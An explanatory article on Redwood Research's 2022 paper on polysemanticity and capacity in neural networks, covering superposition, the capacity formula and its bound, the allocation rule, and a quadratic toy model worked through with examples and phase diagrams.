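# "Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" (Scherlis et al., 2022)

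## What was the paper trying to explain?

"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" is a theoretical paper from October 2022 about why single neurons in neural networks often respond to several unrelated things. Its authors are Adam Scherlis, Kshitij Sachan, Adam Jermyn, Joe Benton and Buck Shlegeris, most of them at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They treat each layer of a network as having limited space, which training divides among the properties of the input that the network could represent. Some properties get a full portion, some get none, and the rest may have to share space, which produces neurons that respond to several of them. The authors work out the best division exactly for one very small network.

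### Neurons, features and interference

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one such sum together with its activation function. A layer of D neurons produces D numbers for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a D-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

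A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture. Much interpretability research assumes that features correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. The network's weights then determine an embedding vector wᵢ for each feature i. If each feature i has the value xᵢ on some input, the layer's activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, or Wx, where the columns of W are the embedding vectors and x is the vector of feature values.

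The simplest way to read a feature back is to measure how far the layer's point lies along that feature's embedding vector. This works without error when all the embedding vectors are perpendicular, but a D-dimensional space has room for only D perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two of its features have the embedding vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An input that contains only the second feature, at value 1, puts the layer at the point (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the first vector then gives 0.6 even though the first feature is absent, an error called interference.

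How much harm interference does depends on how often it happens, which depends on how sparse the features are. A feature is sparse if the probability p that it is present is small. Two independent features that each appear on one input in a hundred appear together on only one in ten thousand.

### Why polysemantic neurons are a problem

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. In a well-known example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described in *Zoom In* a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the neuron was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, the researchers generated images that excite it as strongly as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with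 no sign of a common element.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network by following its connections. A weight between two monosemantic neurons is easy to interpret, as when a wheel detector excites a car detector. But Olah and colleagues pointed out that if each neuron has five meanings, a single weight amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

The problem matters most for language models, where neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). That paper, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and a co-author at Harvard, was Redwood's starting point. Its authors were motivated by safety and wanted a way to be confident that a model would never, for example, deliberately deceive. They thought a complete list of the model's features would be a strong tool for that. If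 every neuron stood for one feature, listing the neurons would provide it.

### Superposition and other causes

*Zoom In* offered a guess at the cause of polysemanticity. One layer of InceptionV1 had a clean car detector, built from wheels below and windows above. The next layer had no separate car neuron and spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs. Since the network had already isolated cars, the mixing could not be explained by difficulty in telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that it saved neurons, and that later layers could still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs did not appear together. They called this superposition, a term that now means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping embedding vectors.

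Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) shows this with two features and two neurons. If the features have embedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron represents one feature. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features. The vectors are still perpendicular, so projecting the activations onto either one recovers its feature exactly. The neurons respond to both features only because the vectors don't line up with the neuron axes, and rotating the vectors back restores one feature per neuron.

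Scherlis and his co-authors begin by illustrating polysemanticity that rotating the axes can remove, then set it aside. Their measure of how much room a feature takes up, its capacity, depends only on the lengths of the embedding vectors and the angles between them, so rotating all the vectors together doesn't change it. They therefore try to explain only the polysemanticity that remains under any rotation because features outnumber dimensions.

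The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. A neuron can come to represent several features even when the network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks, in which random starting weights can push several features toward the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

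Even the observation that a neuron has certain meanings should be treated with caution. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the inputs that most strongly excite a random direction form coherent-looking patterns about as often as those for a real neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, likewise warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. The Redwood theory covers one cause of polysemanticity, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

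### Anthropic's toy model

Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* on 14 September 2022. Its authors wanted to show superposition in a network small enough that there could be no dispute about what the features were. They therefore made the features up. Each input x is a list of N numbers, and each number is one feature, which is zero most of the time if the features are sparse and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the N numbers into D dimensions, with D smaller than N, and then reconstruct them:

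x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by W does the squeezing. Multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own embedding vector. The bias b shifts each reading up or down before the ReLU removes whatever is negative, so a slightly negative bias can wipe out small amounts of interference. Training then minimises a weighted squared error, summed over inputs and features:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

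Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a number that sets how much an error on that feature counts. (Redwood's model also has importances, but they enter in a different place.)

In one of the first experiments, the network had 20 features, 5 dimensions and importances that fell by 30 percent from each feature to the next. A version without the ReLU always learned only the five most important features. With the ReLU, training gave the same result as long as the features were always present. As the features became sparser, the network began to store more than five. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, initially in pairs with exactly opposite embedding vectors.

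Shi and colleagues use a small calculation to show why sharing a dimension between features can reduce error. Take two features that are each either 0 or 1, present independently with probability p, and a single dimension to hold them. One option is to store the first feature perfectly and always report the second as absent, which gives an expected squared error of p. The other is to store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, with one ReLU reading the positive side and another reading the negative side. This makes no error when only one feature is present, but when both are, they cancel to zero and both readings are wrong, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, the expected errors are 0.05 for the first option and 0.005 for the second. The advantage depends on the ReLU, because with this shared code no purely linear readout recovers more than half of either feature's variance,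 however sparse the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found that a network may ignore a feature, represent it in a dimension shared with other features, or give it a dimension of its own. To see when each happens, they trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and the second feature's importance, from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much. When they plotted the results, they fell into regions with sharp boundaries, like those between ice, water and steam in a phase diagram.

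"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) also explained why the switch is abrupt in this small case. There are three natural ways to store two features in one dimension: keep only the first, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. The paper calculated the loss of each. As sparsity or importance changes, a different arrangement comes to have the lowest loss, and the best arrangement switches abruptly. The same paper compared four arrangements of three features in two dimensions in this way. The method requires someone to write down the candidate arrangements beforehand, which soon becomes impractical with many features of unequal importance.

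A second regularity was stranger. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the authors computed what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied, a quantity they called feature dimensionality. (It is the same quantity as Redwood's capacity.) The values clustered at a few simple fractions, each of which belonged to a geometric figure:

| Arrangement of the embedding vectors | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
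|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues connected the figures to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges spread out over a sphere. They suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their toy model. They also noticed that the fractions seemed to add up to the number of dimensions whenever the features were packed efficiently "in some sense". They didn't prove this or explain in general how a network divides its dimensions among features. The Redwood authors tried to fill those gaps.

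### How the two teams worked together

Redwood's work began before Anthropic's paper was public. Anthropic had shared preliminary results with several outside researchers and published their comments with the paper. In one comment, Sachan, then a research intern at Redwood, reported that Redwood had replicated every plot in the sections on basic results and phase changes, as well as the plot of uniform superposition. Redwood's team had written its own code, working from an early draft. Sachan also reported a finding that was not in Anthropic's paper. The phase diagrams looked quite different with different activation functions, so some functions seemed to produce more polysemanticity than others.

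Anthropic's authors replied that Redwood's analysis had "significantly advanced our own understanding of the issue". They thanked Sachan for questions that pushed them to clarify the phase change, and Shlegeris, Scherlis and Jermyn for insights into the mathematics of the toy problem. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, in turn drew one of the figures in Redwood's paper, and its authors thank him and his colleague Nicholas Schiefer for discussions.

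Given this much contact, the two papers are not independent evidence. Redwood's replication does check Anthropic's experiments, but the people who developed Redwood's theory already knew which patterns it had to reproduce.

### Dates, authorship and the authors' own view

The Redwood paper first appeared on 4 October 2022, twenty days after Anthropic's, and was last revised in March 2025. In revising it, the authors corrected several mistakes in the equations that a reader had pointed out on the forum where they announced the work. The paper lists five authors, who thank the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt for comments. In the announcement, Shlegeris counts Steinhardt as a sixth author.

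Shlegeris wrote that the team was unsure how important or useful the result was, and that for Redwood it felt more like a side project than core research. The team suspected that the idea of a capacity budget captures something important about how real networks train, though he expected what happens in large models to be much messier. He also saw value in having a few extremely simple cases of polysemanticity that people understand very well. Methods for interpreting networks should be able to handle polysemantic neurons, and the team had already found its toy model a helpful test case while developing such methods.

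## How is a limited number of dimensions divided among features?

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) measure each feature's share of a layer's dimensions by its capacity. For a feature i with embedding vector wᵢ, this is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself, so the denominator equals the numerator plus the squared overlap of wᵢ with each other feature's vector. The capacity is 1 if no other vector overlaps wᵢ, and it falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. A feature whose embedding vector is zero has capacity 0 by convention.

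Elhage and colleagues wrote feature dimensionality as ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by ‖wᵢ‖² gives the formula for Cᵢ.

### Small cases

Two features that share one dimension, with embedding vectors 1 and −1, have a squared overlap of 1, so each has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Their capacities sum to 1, the number of dimensions.

Three unit vectors at 120° to each other in a plane have pairwise dot products of −1/2. If each vector represents a feature, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The total is 2, which is again all the capacity available in two dimensions.

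Two unit vectors at 45° in a plane have a dot product of about 0.71, whose square is 1/2. Each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, as in the triangle, but the total is only 4/3. Making the vectors perpendicular would raise both capacities to 1, so this arrangement leaves two thirds of a dimension unused.

The lengths of overlapping vectors also affect their capacities. If the two vectors on the line are 2 and −1, the longer one has capacity 16/(16 + 4) = 4/5 and the shorter one has capacity 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5. The total is still 1.

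Capacity also has a statistical meaning. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each is read back along its own embedding vector. Scherlis and colleagues show that Cᵢ is then the squared correlation between feature i's true value and its reading, which equals the share of the feature's variance that the reading explains.

A feature's capacity does not determine how well a nonlinear network can use the feature. The capacity formula squares every dot product, so it ignores the sign of an overlap. Two features with the same vector on a line each have capacity 1/2, as do two features with opposite vectors. A ReLU can separate the opposite pair whenever only one feature is present, but no decoder can tell which of two features with identical vectors was active. Shi and colleagues therefore describe capacity as a geometric statistic, which specifies neither a decoder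 nor its accuracy. Any number of features can share D dimensions, because their shares can be small.

### Why capacities never total more than D

Scherlis and his co-authors proved this bound in two ways. A shorter proof appears in *Spectral Superposition* by Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026). It uses the D-by-D matrix F = WWᵀ, which combines the embedding vectors of all the features. The denominator of the capacity formula is wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so

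Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the squared dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths. Applying it to the vectors F^(1/2)wᵢ and F^(−1/2)wᵢ, whose dot product is wᵢ·wᵢ, gives

(wᵢ·wᵢ)² ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ)

Here F⁺ is the inverse of F if the embedding vectors span the whole space. If they don't, it is the inverse within the subspace they do span, and the same goes for F^(−1/2). Dividing both sides by wᵢᵀFwᵢ leaves

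Cᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ

The quantity ℓᵢ is called a leverage score. The leverage scores of all the features add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WᵀF⁺W, which equals the trace of F⁺F. This trace is the rank of W, the number of dimensions that the embedding vectors span. The rank is at most D, so the capacities also total at most D.

### An alternative definition

The leverage score is itself a reasonable measure of capacity, and Scherlis and his co-authors proposed it as an alternative in an appendix, though they describe it differently. They rotate and stretch the layer's space until the embedding vectors are spread evenly in all directions, then take the squared length of each new vector, which equals ℓᵢ.

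The two definitions give different capacities for the pair at 45°. Both leverage scores are 1, so by this measure no capacity is wasted. Each feature can be read without error along a direction perpendicular to the other feature's vector. The original definition gives each feature only 2/3 because it assumes that each is read along its own vector.

Scherlis and colleagues guessed that the leverage score corresponds to the best possible linear readout, but said they hadn't checked the mathematics. The guess is correct. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the layer's activation vector has covariance matrix F, and its covariance with feature i is wᵢ. The largest share of the feature's variance that a linear readout can explain is therefore wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, by the standard regression formula.

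Under the alternative definition, the total is always the rank of W. Almost any matrix therefore uses the full budget, so the total no longer distinguishes good arrangements from wasteful ones. Leverage scores can also change abruptly. Two unit vectors in a plane have scores of 1 each at any angle, however small, but 1/2 each once they coincide. Their original capacities fall smoothly from 1 to 1/2 as the angle shrinks from 90° to zero. When the original capacities add up to D, every Cᵢ equals its ℓᵢ, so the two definitions agree, as they do at the optimum of Redwood's quadratic model. "Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" leaves open which version would be more useful in realistic networks.

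In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used the alternative, leverage scores, to measure the effective number of dimensions per feature in Anthropic's toy model. They held the total at the layer's width and calculated how the shares shift when some features appear slightly more often than others. In every setting they tested, the more frequent features received larger shares and had less interference. But they first rescale every embedding vector to length 1, so their scores match the appendix definition only when the original vectors are equally long. For the vectors 2 and −1 on a line, they would get 1/2 and 1/2 instead of 4/5 and 1/5.

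### The allocation rule

Different embedding matrices can have the same capacities. The pair at 45° and a pair at 135° have the same capacities, but in Anthropic's model the pair at 135° has negative interference, which the ReLU can remove. Scherlis and colleagues therefore first find the best matrix for each list of capacities. The loss L then depends only on the capacities, and the problem is to minimise it while keeping each Cᵢ between 0 and 1 and their total at most D.

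The marginal benefit of feature i, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. If two features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1 and their marginal benefits differ, moving a little capacity to the one with the higher benefit lowers the loss. At the best allocation, all features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1 therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature can have capacity 1 only if its marginal benefit there is at least λ, and capacity 0 only if its marginal benefit there is at most λ.

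In an invented example of the rule, two dimensions are divided among four features, and the marginal benefit of each feature is a(2 − C), with a equal to 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Feature | Marginal benefit at capacity 0 | Marginal benefit at capacity 1 | Best capacity | Marginal benefit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

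The common threshold is 3.6. Feature 1 stays above it even with a full dimension, and feature 4 stays below it even with nothing, so features 2 and 3 share the other dimension. If the layer had a third dimension, features 1, 2 and 3 would each get their own, and feature 4 would still get nothing.

This explains why many features in the toy models end up with a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. A feature shares dimensions only if its marginal benefit equals the threshold at some capacity between 0 and 1.

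The derivation assumes that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, and that every allocation within the limits can be realised by some embedding matrix. It also requires the loss L to be differentiable. The first assumption ensures that all the available capacity gets used. It holds in Redwood's quadratic model but has to be checked for any other model. A theorem described below proves the second assumption for allocations that use all the available capacity. The derivation doesn't depend on the exact formula for capacity, so the rule would also work with another measure that satisfies both assumptions.

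### Diminishing and increasing returns

In the example, capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each further increase helps a feature less than the last. If the total loss is also a sum of separate terms, one per feature, any allocation that satisfies the rule is the best one.

With increasing returns, a feature's marginal benefit grows as it gets more capacity. Scherlis and colleagues state that every feature then has capacity 0 or 1, so superposition does not occur. This is true when the loss is a sum of separate terms. Suppose that two features compete for one dimension and have marginal benefits 3(1 + C) and 2(1 + C), where C is each feature's own capacity. The marginal benefits are equal when the first feature has 0.2 and the second 0.8, but this split lowers the loss by only 2.9, the least of any split. Giving the whole dimension to the second feature lowers it by 3, and giving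 it to the first lowers it by 4.5.

More generally, if two features both have fractional capacities, shifting some capacity from one to the other in the right direction lowers the loss, so at most one feature can have a fractional capacity at the optimum. Since the capacities add up to D, which is a whole number, there can't be exactly one fractional capacity either.

The claim can fail when features' losses interact. Moving a small amount ε of capacity from feature j to feature i, starting where their marginal benefits are equal, changes the loss by about

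½ε² (∂²L/∂Cᵢ² + ∂²L/∂Cⱼ² − 2 ∂²L/∂Cᵢ∂Cⱼ)

Increasing returns make the first two terms negative. But if capacity for one feature makes capacity for the other much more valuable, the mixed derivative is strongly negative and the whole expression can be positive. For instance, suppose two features reduce the loss by C₁² + C₂² + 4C₁C₂. Each has increasing returns, yet giving one feature a full dimension reduces the loss by 1, while giving each feature half a dimension reduces it by 1.5. Something similar could happen in a network whose task requires two features together. The claim holds in Redwood's quadratic model because the losses separate there.

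### Arrangements that use the whole budget

Scherlis and colleagues call an embedding matrix efficient if its capacities add up to D. One way to get an efficient matrix is to make D of the vectors perpendicular and set the rest to zero. Another is to spread the vectors evenly, so that

WWᵀ = A·I

for some positive number A, where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a tight frame. It has the property that the squared dot products of the vectors with any unit vector add up to A, whichever direction the unit vector points in. The three vectors at 120° form a tight frame with A = 3/2. The vectors don't have to balance around the origin, because flipping the sign of one of them leaves WWᵀ unchanged. The Redwood paper calls this arrangement semiorthogonal, or an "everything bagel".

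In a tight frame, wᵢᵀFwᵢ equals A‖wᵢ‖², so the capacity formula reduces to ‖wᵢ‖²/A. Features with longer vectors therefore have more capacity, and the shorter vectors are closer together.

According to the paper's first theorem on efficient matrices, any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that sums to D belongs to some tight frame. Benton's proof builds such lists in small steps. A feature's capacity can be split between two features without disturbing the others. If N features can have capacities C₁ to C_N in D dimensions, they can also have capacities 1 − C₁ to 1 − C_N in N − D dimensions. The triangle can be built from one feature that fills a line. Splitting its capacity twice gives three features with 1/3 each, still on a line, and taking the complements gives three features with 2/3 each in two dimensions.

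The second theorem describes every efficient matrix. The features with nonzero vectors divide into blocks, each block occupies a subspace perpendicular to all the others, and the vectors within a block form a tight frame in that subspace. The proof of the budget bound by Ivanov and colleagues also shows why. If the capacities add up to D, every Cᵢ must equal its leverage score, which requires equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Equality holds only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Because F is symmetric, eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and the vectors that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame.

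Features in different blocks don't interfere with each other, and the capacities within a block add up to its number of dimensions. The four-feature example needs two blocks. Feature 1 has a dimension of its own. Features 2 and 3 share a perpendicular line, where their vectors are 2 and −1, so their capacities are the required 4/5 and 1/5.

The theorem also accounts for the fractions in Anthropic's experiments. If p vectors of equal length form a block in d dimensions, each has capacity d/p, which is 2/5 for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues had also noticed that some expected fractions were missing, such as the 3/5 that each of five features would get from an equal share of three dimensions. Five charges cannot be equally spaced on a sphere, and their best arrangement is a triangle around the middle with a point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found shares of 2/3 for the triangle and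 1/2 for the poles, because the two groups are separate blocks with total capacities of 2 and 1.

However, the capacities in a block do not determine how its vectors are arranged. For example, four unit vectors in a plane each have capacity 1/2 whether they form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other or two perpendicular pairs, one rotated 30° from the other.

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (August 2026), Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues restate the Redwood result using frame theory. They note that the Redwood paper's "everything bagels" are tight frames, which maximise its measure of capacity. They credit Ivanov and colleagues with the result about perpendicular combinations of tight frames, but it is already the Redwood paper's second theorem.

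A network with one large block can divide capacity among its features in any way, but the division fixes the relative lengths of all their vectors. A network with many small blocks can rescale each block without changing any capacity, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number. Small blocks are easier to interpret, because a suitable rotation of the neuron axes leaves each neuron responding to only a few features. Scherlis and colleagues expect neurons in a large block to respond to many features at once.

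## What does the quadratic model predict?

Applying the allocation rule requires a formula for how a network's loss depends on its capacities. Scherlis and colleagues found one for a small network that does a simple calculation. Its inputs are N independent features, x₁ to x_N, which all have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has to predict a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

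where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has D neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The output is the sum of these squares plus a bias b:

ỹ = Σₐ (Σᵢ Wₐᵢxᵢ)² + b

The network could do this perfectly with N neurons, one per feature, but not with fewer. For example, suppose a single neuron has to predict x₁² + x₂². If both its weights are 1, it outputs (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, which has an extra 2x₁x₂ term. Anthropic's toy model has to store features and recover them, whereas this one has to use a few shared neurons to compute what many dedicated neurons would.

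The sum of the squared neurons is the squared length of the vector Wx. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so the neuron axes play no special role. The model predicts which features share dimensions, but not how those features line up with individual neurons.

### The expected loss

The loss is the squared error (ỹ − y)². The error itself is xᵀMx + b, where M is WᵀW minus the diagonal matrix of importances. Squaring it produces products of four feature values. Because the features are independent and have mean 0, a product averages to zero if any feature appears in it exactly once. Two sorts of product survive: fourth powers of one feature, whose average is the kurtosis k, and products of two different features' squares, whose average is 1. Collecting them gives

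E[L] = (k − 1) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ² + (b + Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} Mᵢⱼ²

The best bias is −Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ, which removes the middle term. Writing nᵢ for the squared length of feature i's embedding vector, the diagonal entries of M are nᵢ − vᵢ and the others are wᵢ·wⱼ, so

E[L] = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum with nᵢ − vᵢ measures how far the network's output is from matching the target's correlations with each xᵢ². The target y has covariance (k − 1)vᵢ with xᵢ², and the output has covariance (k − 1)nᵢ. The sum with wᵢ·wⱼ measures correlations with xᵢxⱼ, which has covariance 2wᵢ·wⱼ with the output but none with the target. Scherlis and his co-authors call these "hallucinated correlations".

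By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the other features add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ². The loss is therefore

E[L] = Σᵢ [(k − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)]

Each bracket contains the length and capacity of only one feature. All interference with that feature enters through its capacity, whichever features cause it. This surprised the authors, and it makes the model solvable.

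Differentiating with respect to Cᵢ gives a marginal benefit of 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². The formula still holds when each length adjusts to its best value for the available capacity, because a small change in length has no effect on the loss at that point. The marginal benefit is never negative, so the best network uses its whole capacity budget.

### The best allocation

For a given capacity, the best squared length is

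nᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢCᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

Putting this into the marginal benefit gives

2 [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

If k is greater than 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish. At k = 3 returns are constant, and below 3 they increase.

When returns diminish, all the features that share dimensions must have the same marginal benefit, and so the same ratio nᵢ/Cᵢ. The paper calls this ratio λ. It also uses λ for the threshold in its general rule, but these are different quantities: in the quadratic model the threshold marginal benefit is 2λ². Setting nᵢ/Cᵢ = λ and solving for the capacity gives

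Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)λ) − 2/(k − 3)

A feature gets no capacity if the result is below 0, which happens when vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1). It gets a full dimension to itself if the result is above 1, which happens when vᵢ is above λ. The capacities must add up to D, which determines λ.

Scherlis and colleagues derived this solution by assuming that any combination of lengths and capacities was possible, then checked that some embedding matrix has the required values. Such a matrix exists because the features that share dimensions have squared lengths proportional to their capacities, as in a tight frame. A feature with a full dimension is perpendicular to all the others, so its length can take any value, and the best is nᵢ = vᵢ. The solution therefore has one large block for all the features that share dimensions, plus a separate dimension for each of the most important features.

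If k is 3 or less, the D most important features take all the capacity and the rest get none.

### Kurtosis and sparsity

The kurtosis of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power. Taking fourth powers magnifies large values, so kurtosis is high for a feature that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. The kurtosis of a normal distribution is 3, and that of a uniform distribution is 1.8.

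Sparsity raises a feature's kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and is zero otherwise, its values when present must be larger by a factor of 1/√p to keep the variance at 1. Their fourth powers are then larger by a factor of 1/p², but they occur on only a fraction p of inputs, so the average fourth power rises by a factor of 1/p. The feature's overall kurtosis is therefore its kurtosis when present, divided by p.

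The sparsity that features need before they share dimensions depends on their distribution. A feature that is uniform around zero when present has k = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 only if p is below 0.6. One that is normally distributed when present has k = 3/p, so any sparsity is enough. A feature that takes only the values +a and −a when present has k = 1/p, so it has to be absent more than two thirds of the time.

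A feature can also have high kurtosis without being sparse. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6 although its values are almost never exactly zero. An on/off feature that is on 90 percent of the time has a kurtosis of about 8 once its mean is shifted to 0, because its rare "off" values are then the extreme ones.

Higher kurtosis increases the loss from ignoring a feature relative to the loss from interference. The variance of xᵢ² is k − 1, so a missing square adds more loss as k rises. The variance of xᵢxⱼ is always 1, however sparse the features are, because sparser features are active together less often but have larger values when they are. At k = 3, the loss is exactly twice the sum of the squared entries of M, so errors on squares and on products count equally. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation of a diagonal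 matrix under this measure keeps its D largest entries and drops the others. When k is above 3, errors on squares count for more, so accepting some false products to reduce those errors lowers the loss.

The change from a dedicated neuron to a shared one already appears with two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron represents only one feature, the expected loss is k − 1. If the features share the neuron, each with a capacity of 1/2 and the length that minimizes the loss, the expected loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). The losses are equal at k = 3, and sharing is better for any higher k. At k = 18, the loss is about 3.6 with sharing and 17 with a dedicated neuron.

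### A worked example

Take six features with importances 4, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and three neurons. Each feature is present on a tenth of inputs and uniform when present, so k = 18. The formula for capacity becomes

Cᵢ = 1.133vᵢ/λ − 0.133

Guess that feature 1 has its own dimension and feature 6 gets nothing. The other four features, with a total importance of 3.5, then share two dimensions:

1.133 × 3.5/λ − 4 × 0.133 = 2

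This gives λ ≈ 1.566. The guess was right, since feature 1's importance of 4 is above λ and feature 6's importance of 0.1 is below 2λ/17 ≈ 0.18.

| Feature | Importance | Capacity | Squared length | Marginal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

One network with these capacities computes

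ỹ = (2x₁)² + (0.96x₂ + 0.57x₃ − 0.57x₄)² + (0.78x₃ + 0.78x₄ + 0.60x₅)² + 0.47

When the brackets are multiplied out, the coefficients of x₂², x₃² and x₄² are about 0.92, and the coefficient of x₅² is about 0.36. All four are a little too small because shorter vectors interfere less. The expansion also contains false products, including about 1.1x₂x₃ and −1.1x₂x₄. The bias of 0.47 makes up for the average of what the network leaves out.

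With shared dimensions, the expected loss is about 5.2, of which 4.4 comes from false products and 0.8 from missing or undersized squares. A network that dedicates its three dimensions to features 1, 2 and 3 has no false products but misses three squares, so its expected loss is 17 × (1² + 0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 21.4. Sharing therefore reduces the loss by about three quarters. Always predicting the average of y gives a loss of about 327, so even the dedicated network captures most of the variation.

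When features are always present, k falls to 1.8 and the ranking reverses. The shared weights now give a loss of about 4.5, nearly all of it from false products, which contribute as much as before. Three dedicated dimensions give a loss of only 0.8 × 1.26 ≈ 1.0.

The formula also shows how sharing spreads as the features become sparser. When p is between 0.6 and 0.3, features 2, 3 and 4 share two dimensions and have a capacity of 2/3 each. Feature 5 joins them once p falls below 0.3, and feature 6 joins once p falls below about 0.053. Feature 1 never shares a dimension, however sparse the features are. As they become very sparse, λ approaches 1.8, which is well below feature 1's importance. The other five features then divide two dimensions in proportion to their importances.

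### The phase diagram

Scherlis and colleagues summarised the model's behaviour in a phase diagram for six features and three neurons. Five of the features have importance 1, and the diagram shows the capacity of the sixth as its importance and the sparsity of all the features vary. Its boundaries follow from the solution above. For features that are uniform when present, they are:

| Probability of being present | Kurtosis | Importance below which the feature gets nothing | Importance above which it has its own dimension |
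|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.125 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

When features are present more than 60 percent of the time, the sixth feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as its importance passes 1, the importance of the features it competes with. Because returns to capacity are increasing, splitting capacity between features has no benefit.

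For sparser features, the change is gradual. When k = 18, the feature's capacity rises from 0.21 at an importance of 0.5 to 0.5 when all six features are equally important, and to 0.95 at an importance of 2. It reaches 1 at an importance of 2.125.

As the features become still sparser, the lower boundary falls towards zero, so almost any feature gets some capacity. The upper boundary never rises above 2.5. In the limit, capacities are proportional to importances. When the sixth feature has a full dimension, the other five have 2/5 of a dimension each, so the limiting boundary is 1 ÷ (2/5) = 2.5.

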